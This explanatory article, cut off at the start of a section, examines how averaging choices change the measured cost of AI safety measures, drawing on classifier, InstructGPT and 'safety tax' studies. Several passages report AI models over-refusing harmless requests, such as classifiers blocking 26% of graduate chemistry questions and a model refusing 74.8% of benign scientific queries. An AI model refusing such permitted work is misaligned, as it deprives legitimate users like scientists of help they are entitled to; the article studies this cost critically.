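# How Averages, Worst Cases and Per-User Counts Change the Measured Cost of AI Safety Measures

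## What it means to add up the cost of a safety measure

A safety measure is any step a developer takes to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether it changes the model or only its deployment. For example, developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and they add software that checks what users ask and what the model answers. A safeguard is a safety measure added around a deployed model. The usual example is a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts requests into those the model may answer and those it may not.

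Safety measures also make a system less useful to some people who mean no harm. A toxicologist asks how a poison acts on the liver and gets no answer, while a novelist uses the same system all year without noticing a restriction. Calculating a measure's overall cost requires combining many separate losses, most of them zero, into one figure. This step is called aggregation, and the same losses can produce a figure of 1% or 80% depending on the method.

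The best-known name for such losses is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's page on the subject, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to February 2017, was about extra development time, but most later writers mean lost performance.

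### A difference between two systems

The cost of a safety measure is the usefulness that a legitimate user loses on a given task, compared with the same system without the measure. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, wrote that there is a performance tax on a capability when an aligned model performs worse on it than an unaligned model. He counted restrictions on legitimate uses as part of this tax. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety settings that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

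Amanda Askell and colleagues ran an early version of the comparison in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They tested language models on programming problems with and without a prompt meant to bring out helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt. The two larger ones, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better, so their cost on these problems was negative, which the definition allows.

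A more recent version replaces test scores with preferences. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares answers from a safety-aligned model with answers from an unaligned one, and defines safety cost in each language as the probability that the unaligned model's answer is more helpful. If ties aren't allowed, two identical models would each win half the time, so a cost of 0.5 would mean no loss. The study then subtracts the English figure from that of every other language. The difference shows whether the safety-aligned model's answers lose more often in Korean, for example, than in English, but not how much worse the losing answers are.

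A safety measure can make a system less useful by causing it to block a request or return a worse answer. The system may also answer just as well but take longer or use more computing, which somebody has to pay for. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry also includes developers' time, and Leike has separate categories for development expense and delay before release. These fall on the developer first and matter here only when they reach the user as a higher price or a slower service.

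Leike also suggested a way to put lost performance and extra computing on one scale, by asking how much more computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's performance. If it gets there by producing two answers and keeping the better one, it uses twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. In his next example, the model needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one attempt on the rest, and he put this tax at 40%. A correction on the LessWrong page *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* gives the right figure, 30%, because four attempts on a tenth of the tasks and one on the rest add up to 130% of the original computing. That 30% is an average over all tasks, with a tax of 300% on a tenth of them and none on the rest.

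The harm that a measure prevents is a separate quantity from its cost. Anyone deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs both figures, because a costly one can still be well worth having. Subtracting one from the other too early hides the fact that they affect different people. A virologist who gets a poor answer bears the cost, while the benefit goes to people whom an attack would otherwise have hurt. An attacker's frustration does not count as a cost, since frustrating attackers is the purpose of the measure. The costs that count are false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or diverts, and over-refusals, which are harmless requests that the model itself declines.

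### The loss table

Write V₀(u,t) for the usefulness of the system to user u on task t without the measure, and V₁(u,t) for its usefulness with the measure in place. The loss is the share that disappears:

L(u,t) = [V₀(u,t) − V₁(u,t)] / V₀(u,t)

A value of 0 means the user loses nothing, and a value of 1 means the user loses everything. A negative value means the measure helped. These values form a table with a row for each user and a column for each task. Many cells are empty because most people never attempt most tasks.

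The LessWrong entry describes two extreme cases: "No Tax", where alignment sacrifices no performance, and "Max Tax", where it sacrifices all of it. In the table, every cell is zero in the first case and one in the second, so it makes no difference how the cells are added up. Real measures produce a mixture of values, and any single figure then depends on three choices.

An analyst first chooses the unit of count, or what counts as one case: a request, a session, a task, a user, an organisation or a group of people. Each case then needs a weight. Equal weights are common, but the analyst can also weight users by how much they use the system, or tasks by how much they matter. Finally, the analyst chooses a summary function, which turns the weighted losses into one number. The mean gives the average loss, Σ wᵢLᵢ, where Lᵢ is the loss in case i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The maximum gives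 the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss in any single case. A third option is to count the cases with any loss, regardless of its size.

### Two safeguards compared

In a hypothetical system, 1,000 users each send 100 harmless requests, 100,000 in all. Each request loses all its value if blocked and none if answered. Safeguard A blocks one request from every user. Safeguard B blocks 80 of the 100 requests from each of ten specialists and none from anyone else. The example assumes that both safeguards prevent the same amount of harm, so they differ only in the value users lose.

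Safeguard A blocks 1,000 requests, or 1% of the total, and Safeguard B blocks 800, or 0.8%, so B has the lower average loss.

| Measure | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all requests | 1% | 0.8% | B |
| Loss of the median user | 1% | 0% | B |
| Share of users who lose anything | 100% | 1% | B |
| Loss of the worst-off user | 1% | 80% | A |
| Loss on the worst single request | 100% | 100% | Neither |

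Two of these rows are natural readings of "cost per user", and they rank the safeguards in opposite orders. Safeguard A affects a hundred times as many people, but the worst-affected user loses eighty times as much under Safeguard B. A developer could publish either figure as "impact on users" without misstating anything. The last row shows that a worst case means little unless the unit is specified, because the maximum over single requests is 100% for any safeguard that ever blocks anything.

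Even if we compare safeguards by their mean block rates, the ranking can depend on whether the mean gives equal weight to requests or to users. Suppose the specialists are heavy users who send 1,000 requests each, while safeguard A still blocks 1% of each user's requests and safeguard B still blocks 80% of the specialists' requests. B then blocks 8,000 of the 109,000 total requests, or 7.3%, compared with 1% for A. But if each user counts equally, B's average is still 0.8%, which is lower than A's 1%.

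The choice of what to count can matter as much. If each user's 100 requests make up ten tasks of ten requests each, and one blocked request is enough to spoil a task, Safeguard A ruins one task in ten for everybody, an average loss of 10%. Safeguard B ruins between eight and ten of each specialist's ten tasks, depending on how the blocked requests fall, but because only ten people are affected, its average loss over all tasks is between 0.8% and 1%. The two safeguards were nearly tied when counted by request, but counted by task, A's average loss is at least ten times B's. The assumption that one blocked request spoils a task is harsh, because people often reword the request and carry on. It is more realistic for long automated jobs, where a program sends the requests and nobody is watching.

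All these sums also count eighty blocked requests as exactly eighty times as bad as one, which probably understates the harm from safeguard B. Someone who loses one request in a hundred is inconvenienced, but someone who loses eighty will most likely stop using the system for that work, and so lose the other twenty as well.

### Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers

In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model in two forms, which was unusually close, for a commercial release, to offering the same system with and without a safeguard. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with a new set of classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas and went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure against attack.

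Fable 5's classifiers cover particular subjects. The cybersecurity classifiers cover exploiting software flaws and other offensive work, such as reconnaissance of a target. The biology and chemistry classifiers were so broad at launch that they caught most requests in either field. Others detect distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, also describes classifiers for work on building frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips.

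When a classifier is triggered, Fable 5 does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, at the time the company's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. This is called fallback. Developers who use Anthropic's API get a block with a reason by default, but they can set up fallback themselves.

The same classifier decision can therefore produce two different values in the loss table. For the developer with default settings, the loss on that request is 1. For the app user, it is the gap between Fable 5's answer and Opus 4.8's, which may be large on a hard problem and zero on an easy one. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguard B diverted requests to a weaker model whose answers were worth 70% as much. Each specialist's loss would fall from 80% to 24%, and the average from 0.8% to 0.24%. The share of users affected would stay at 1%,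 because it includes everyone who loses something, regardless of how much.

Many of Fable 5's false positives are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers: Anthropic sets them to trigger on requests it knows are likely to be benign. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer harmful ones do. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the end of June it added a classifier that it says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

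Mythos 5 is a good but limited stand-in for Fable 5 "without the measure". The two share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and so the same safety training. Comparing them therefore measures the cost of the classifiers but not of the training. The right comparison also depends on the field. The first users of Mythos 5 had it without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted biologists a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones.

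The measured cost depends on the baseline. A biologist who used Opus 4.8 before the launch, and whose questions to Fable 5 now fall back to Opus 4.8, is no worse off than before, but by the definition used here she loses the better answer Fable 5 would have given her without the classifiers. The classifiers deprive her of a great deal and a novelist of very little, even if, as one could object, Anthropic was unwilling to put the unguarded model on general release and so never offered it to her. That objection is relevant to whether releasing Fable 5 in this form was a good decision.

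Fallback also complicates the counting. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. Even then, Fable may hand over again if the flagged request is still part of the conversation. One flagged request may therefore lower the quality of the next twenty answers. A count of flagged requests would miss those answers, while a count of affected conversations would include the unaffected answers Fable gave before the switch. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Users can lose money too, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those about biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It bills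 the Opus answer separately.

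## Average loss

Companies that run a safeguard usually average the resulting loss over requests, while researchers who test models usually average it over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If a blocked request loses all its value and an answered one loses none, the average over requests is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. The average over benchmarks is usually the plain arithmetic mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) lists this mean as the default in many well-known test suites, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions in dozens of subjects.

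An average over requests weights each kind of task by its share of traffic, while an average over benchmarks weights every benchmark equally, however rarely people do the kind of work it tests.

### How the weights decide the result

Suppose people use a system for four kinds of task, including chemistry. Safeguard C blocks 40% of harmless chemistry requests and nothing else, and safeguard D blocks 2% of harmless requests of each kind.

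| Task | Share of traffic | Loss under C | Loss under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| Coding | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| General study questions | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Chemistry | 1% | 40% | 2% |
| **Average weighted by traffic** | | **0.4%** | **2%** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **10%** | **2%** |

Weighted by traffic, C costs a fifth as much as D. With equal weights it costs five times as much.

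Equal weights depend on how the analyst divides up the tasks. If she splits chemistry into organic, inorganic and physical chemistry, with the same 40% loss in each, C's average doubles to 20%. If she counts chemistry as part of general study questions, it drops to about 1.3%. Traffic weights avoid this problem because regrouping the requests doesn't change their total, but they depend on who uses the system, which a safeguard can change.

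Any mean also lets a gain in one place cancel a loss in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* shows that a developer whose model trails by Δ on the mean of m benchmarks needs a total of m × Δ extra points to reach the top of the leaderboard, and they can all come from a few benchmarks. A mean can hide a loss caused by a safety measure in the same way. On ten benchmarks, a 20-point fall in chemistry lowers the mean by 2 points, and a 20-point rise in coding restores it. This can happen in practice because some safety measures raise some scores, as Askell and colleagues found with their larger models.

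### Arithmetic and geometric means

The loss used here is a share of the unguarded system's usefulness. Normalising scores this way puts tasks with different units on one scale, but it can make an average depend on which system is the baseline. Suppose system P scores 80 in coding and 20 in chemistry, and system Q scores 40 in both. Relative to P, Q's scores are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% better. If Q is the baseline instead, P's scores are 2 and 0.5, so P looks 25% better.

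Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned computer engineers about this mistake and recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For P and Q, it is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever one is the baseline, so they tie. *fev-bench* (2025), a test suite for forecasting models, also uses the geometric mean so that its ranking doesn't change with the baseline.

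James Smith, a computer designer, replied that the geometric mean was consistent but "consistently wrong". In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988), he judged a computer by how long it takes to finish the work. He used Fleming and Wallace's own example, in which three processors run two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor Y takes 10 and 80 units of time. It is the slowest of the three by weighted arithmetic mean (38) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (23). Smith advised adding up the times before normalising.

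The unguarded system is the natural baseline for a safety measure, so the contradiction between P and Q need not arise. The choice of mean can still change which safeguard appears to lose less usefulness. Suppose one safeguard keeps all of a system's usefulness in coding and 40% in chemistry, while another keeps 65% in both. The first has an arithmetic mean of 70% and a geometric mean of 63%, and the second has 65% on both. The first safeguard therefore loses less usefulness by the arithmetic mean but more by the geometric mean.

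A safeguard that blocks chemistry completely has a geometric mean of zero, however well everything else works. Analysts can avoid this by setting a floor, as *fev-bench* does when it limits ratios to between 0.01 and 100, but the result then depends heavily on the floor they choose. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals, even more, so it can behave much more like a worst case than an average. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a 498-task benchmark that uses the harmonic mean and finds that the ten worst tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score.

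The choice of mean often makes little difference when ranking whole models. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, ranks 26 models almost identically under arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) finds a similar result for energy use, with a rank correlation of at least 0.985 between arithmetic totals and geometric means, where 1 would be an identical order. Smith's paper suggests why. With one program's speed held at 1, the three means barely differed when the other's speed was between 1 and 2, but they differed by orders of magnitude as it rose towards 1,000. A classifier that blocks much of one subject but leaves most others alone produces similarly uneven results, so the choice of mean matters more for safeguards than for most comparisons between models.

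### Published averages for blocking classifiers

The main published averages come from two Anthropic papers on Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are designed to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety measures. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one classifier that read the user's input and another that read the answer as the model produced it. They tested the system on 5,000 random conversations from free and Pro users of Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's blog post announcing the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise was not statistically significant, but the sample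 may have been too small to detect a real rise. A count of 19 in 5,000 would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

The 0.38-point figure also comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. An improved system, using different rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An early prototype, which the researchers built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44%.

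The researchers partly chose the average in advance. They set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed limits, one of which was a rise of no more than 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A low average therefore shows that they stayed within those limits, while the classifiers' quality depends on how many jailbreaks they catch under them.

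The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens (chunks of text) and 600 output tokens, priced at Anthropic's public rates. An average suits this cost fairly well because every exchange passes through the classifiers, so every user bears some of it. An average suits refusals poorly because the 0.38% figure combines a few people who lose a whole answer with nearly everyone else, who loses nothing.

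A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing needed by screening every exchange with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe sends the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. This takes about one fortieth of the computing of the paper's baseline, a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. That baseline used 50% more computing than the previous generation's design, so the saving over the older design is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a remaining overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

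The new system's refusal rate was 0.05%. Anthropic's post calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two rates measure different things.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | Rise of 0.38 points | 0.05% |
| Unit of count | Conversation | Query |
| Traffic | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, free and Pro users | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
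| Subjects covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Correct refusals by the classifiers | Included | Included |
| The model's own refusals | Left out | Left out |

The difference in units alone could account for most of the gap. If a conversation contained eight queries on average and the blocks fell at random, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.4% of conversations. In a closer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues tested their version of the older design on production queries and found that it blocked 0.073%, so the final system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs blocked even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system takes less compute to run and is harder to break.

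Relative figures are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives, which could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 0.1% to 0.04%.

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", whereas the paper counts every query the system refused. If p is the share of queries that are harmful, h the share of those that the system blocks, and f the share of harmless queries that it blocks, the overall refusal rate is

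r = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If one query in 5,000 came from an attacker and the system refused them all, correct refusals would account for 0.02 of the 0.05 percentage points and false positives for the other 0.03. The system therefore wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of queries. The unknown share of attackers matters more when the published rate is lower.

When harmful requests are common, as they are in safety tests, the overall refusal rate can be very misleading. *RefusalBench* (2026) scores models on biology prompts by how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the test but scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 scored better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

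### What a traffic average leaves out

Even a perfectly measured false positive rate doesn't show which kinds of questions are wrongly refused most often. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry prompts from WildChat and found that they blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If such advanced questions made up 1.5% of traffic and the classifiers blocked nothing else, the average would be 0.39%, almost exactly the published figure. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

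Two safeguards can also have the same average loss but burden different people. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their stand-alone classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

Tests built from scientific questions can give much higher refusal rates. In *SciHazard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless scientific queries and GPT-5.4 refused 26%. Researchers chose the questions, so these rates don't predict how often a working scientist gets a refusal. But they do show that a rate of a few hundredths of a percent over all traffic can't be used to estimate the rate in one field.

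A refusal rate also doesn't reflect how much each refusal matters. Under Smith's rule of adding up first, we would divide the total usefulness lost by the total usefulness without the safeguard, Σ(V₀ − V₁)/ΣV₀, which gives valuable requests more weight. If 99 requests are worth one unit each and the hundredth is worth 99, blocking only the hundredth produces a refusal rate of 1% but loses 50% of the total value. Smith could measure his totals in seconds, but there is no such unit for the usefulness of an answer, which is probably why developers publish counts.

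The hardest loss to see is that of people who have stopped using the system. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied how this happens when a developer keeps retraining a model to minimise average loss. In their model, the number of users in group k changes each round according to

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ(t) is the expected number of users in round t, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of its users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

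In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, half the users need the answer −1 and half need 1, but the system has to give everyone the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they need. An answer of 0 treats both groups equally. If chance brings the second group to 51%, the answer with the lowest average loss becomes 0.02, which is closer to what the majority needs. The minority's loss goes up, more of them leave, and the next round of training moves the answer further from what they need. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, when the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), even a tiny imbalance permanently ends the equal treatment.

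The same pattern appeared in a simulation with two groups that began equal in size and had similar accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A training method that gave extra weight to large losses prevented this.

The researchers also collected 1,000 survey responses from online workers, who retyped tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system and said whether they would keep using it. They then simulated retention over time, and the median for the minority dialect was 0.7 with ordinary training and 0.85 with the alternative. This is decent evidence that worse service drives people away, but the workers typed in assigned dialects, and the researchers did not observe real users leaving.

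A published average can fall because the users a safeguard affects most have left. Safeguard B, from the earlier example, blocks 80 of the 100 requests from each of ten specialists among 1,000 users, for an average loss of 0.8%. Suppose the share of people who stay is one minus their loss, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. Eight of the ten specialists then leave. The safeguard now blocks 160 of the remaining 99,200 requests, so the measured average drops to 0.16%, although each remaining specialist still has 80 requests blocked. If we count the eight who left as losing all 100 of their requests, the loss to the original users has risen to 0.96%. That figure would be lower if the eight found another system that served them well.

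Blocking classifiers don't necessarily have the retraining loop that makes things worse in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, took their harmless training examples from contractors and used no live traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve future classifiers. Such data might well reduce false positives for current users, though it would contain few examples from chemists who had already stopped using the system.

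The measured average loss can fall without retraining if people leave. A developer could check this by following everyone who used the system before the safeguard was added, including those who later stopped. People leave for many reasons, so the developer would also need a comparison group whose work the safeguard rarely affects.

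## Loss on each benchmark and each question after safety training

Refusal rates measure the usefulness lost when a safeguard blocks requests. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can also cause wrong answers to questions that aren't blocked. Developers check for this with a capability regression test. They run the same benchmarks before and after training, with the same prompts and scoring, and calculate the change in score on each benchmark. A drop is a capability regression.

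*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) formally defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance stays the same or improves. Because this definition ignores gains, the result depends on whether the analyst applies it before or after averaging across benchmarks. For example, if a model gains 20 points in coding and loses 20 in chemistry, averaging the two changes first gives a tax of zero, but calculating the tax on each benchmark and then averaging gives 10 points.

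### Regressions in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. They trained it on example answers written by people, then used reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers people preferred. They wanted to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, so the losses can't be attributed to safety alone.

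These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
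| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a text supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on some of its original kind of text during reinforcement learning, which removed most of the losses without making people like the answers less. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but on their smallest model, even 100 times the default penalty left regressions on SQuAD and DROP.

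The fix worked better when the prompt included solved examples. The fixed model scored 1.9 points below GPT-3 on DROP with solved examples and 12.3 points below without them. A regression test measures the loss for one style of prompt, and most people who type a question into a chatbot don't add solved examples.

Model size also affects the loss, but inconsistently, so a loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss on a larger one. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested lowered programming scores only in their smaller models. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning without the fix had nearly the opposite pattern. The largest of the three models lost the most on the first four benchmarks in the table. On SQuAD, the smallest model lost 10.8 points, the middle one 10.0 and the largest 17.8. On RTE, however, the smallest model gained 2 points, the middle one lost 10 and the largest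 gained 10, though RTE has only 277 questions.

Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. This is compatible with the regressions because the benchmarks covered only a small part of what customers did. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The training was a clear improvement when weighted by traffic, but a customer who used GPT-3 to translate French would have been worse off.

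### The losses behind the "safety tax"

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most widely cited recent figures in *Safety Tax*. They studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their main model was the open model s1.1-32B. Reasoning training had made it much better at maths and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions.

Huang and colleagues gave the model safety training on one of two sets of 1,000 examples, DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a harmful question with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain examples have long reasoning that varies with the question. To measure harmfulness, they asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

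| | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% |
| **Mean accuracy** | **63.4%** | **32.5%** | **56.3%** |
| Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |

The mean loss was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal made the model far safer, but left it less accurate than it had been before reasoning training, when it averaged 40.8%.

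The losses on individual benchmarks vary widely around these means. Training on DirectRefusal lowered scores most on MATH500 (42.8 points), the benchmark where training on SafeChain lowered them least (4.2 points). The smallest drop with DirectRefusal was 23.2 points, on GPQA, and the largest with SafeChain was 10 points, on AIME24.

The order changes again if we measure the loss as a share of the original score, as in the loss table. After DirectRefusal training, the model lost two thirds of its correct answers on AIME24, compared with 47% on MATH500 and 40% on GPQA.

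The means also give each benchmark equal weight, although the scores are consistent with tests of 30, 198 and 500 questions. If every question counts equally, the average loss rises to 36.8 points with DirectRefusal and falls to 5.2 with SafeChain.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models built from the same base, using only GPQA. Both models lost about 15 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost just 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, which doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' description of the safety tax as a trade-off.

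Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails. After training on 1,000 examples of one short thought followed by a refusal, a model might refuse maths questions, stop thinking too early or reason badly, and all three count as wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written its examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation, as it reports larger losses when the safety examples are less like the model's own writing. Another remedy it describes is to freeze, during safety training, the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

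Huang and colleagues measured the 31-point loss after training on safety examples alone, so it does not show the usual loss from safety training. Ouyang and colleagues had avoided most of their losses by mixing in other text. Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy example answers, and say that their results may not hold for reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the known remedies reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

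### Predicting the loss on each task

Developers usually find these losses after safety training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to predict them before training from the model's internal workings.

A language model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction, v, makes the model safer, and that moving it in another direction, cᵢ, makes it better at task i. Both directions have length 1. The tax rate for the task depends on the angle αᵢ between them:

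τᵢ = (v · cᵢ)² = cos² αᵢ

At a right angle, the rate τᵢ is 0, and safety training can leave performance on the task unchanged. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, which doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its score. A developer who insists on no change in task performance can still move the model along the part of the safety direction that doesn't affect the task. For the same amount of change to the model, she then gets √(1 − τᵢ) of the safety gain she could get without that restriction, or 87% when the rate is 0.25.

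Squaring removes the sign of v · cᵢ, so the rate measures how closely safety and a task are linked but not whether capability will rise or fall. In Young's equations, the rate is 1 both when the two directions are identical, so that safety and capability rise together, and when they are opposite, so that a safety gain lowers capability. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, which is true only in the second case. A developer would also need the sign of v · cᵢ to know whether to expect a loss or a gain.

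The theory also implies that part of the overlap between safety and a task should shrink as models get more dimensions, because that part comes from fitting many unrelated features into a limited space. The rest comes from the task itself, and a larger model would not remove it. Young's example is chemistry, where the knowledge needed for legitimate work may be the same knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds.

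Young assumes that the model represents safety and skills as linear directions, that training changes the model only slightly, and that one average shift can represent the different shifts on different inputs. The last assumption suits benchmark averages but gives no information about particular questions.

Nobody has yet tested the predictions. Young reports no experiments, leaves a test to future work, and calls the matches with earlier results retrospective. At least one of these matches is weak. Young credits Huang and colleagues with showing that reasoning declines more than other abilities, but they measured accuracy only on reasoning benchmarks, so they could not compare it with other abilities. A proper test would measure the angles first, then train the model, and check whether the tasks with the highest predicted losses were the ones that got worse.

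### How the test setup changes the measured loss

Even a simple before-and-after comparison can give several results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) examines how people adapt a finished model to their own task, which can weaken its safety training. It compares LoRA, a common adaptation method that needs relatively little compute, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the result to protect the safety training. The loss from the safety measure is LoRA's accuracy minus SafeLoRA's.

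For each model they picked out two SafeLoRA versions, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers and the one with the highest accuracy. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.8% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Llama 8B | 68.5% | 49.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
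| Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 71.0% | 81.6% |

For Llama 8B, the safest version of SafeLoRA loses 18.7 points of accuracy and the most accurate version loses 0.7, although their rates of harmful answers are close, at 2.5% and 3.2%. For Qwen 8B, accuracy falls by 6 points or rises by 5, depending on the version.

The safety measurements are just as fragile. Some models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they answered harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, marked many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that training Llama 8B on GSM8K made it safer on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

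Format can distort capability scores in the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a program to extract each final answer, and they warn that small differences in format may have lowered some scores. Software that requires a fixed format could fail completely on an answer that a person might read without noticing any loss.

### Questions that the model used to get right

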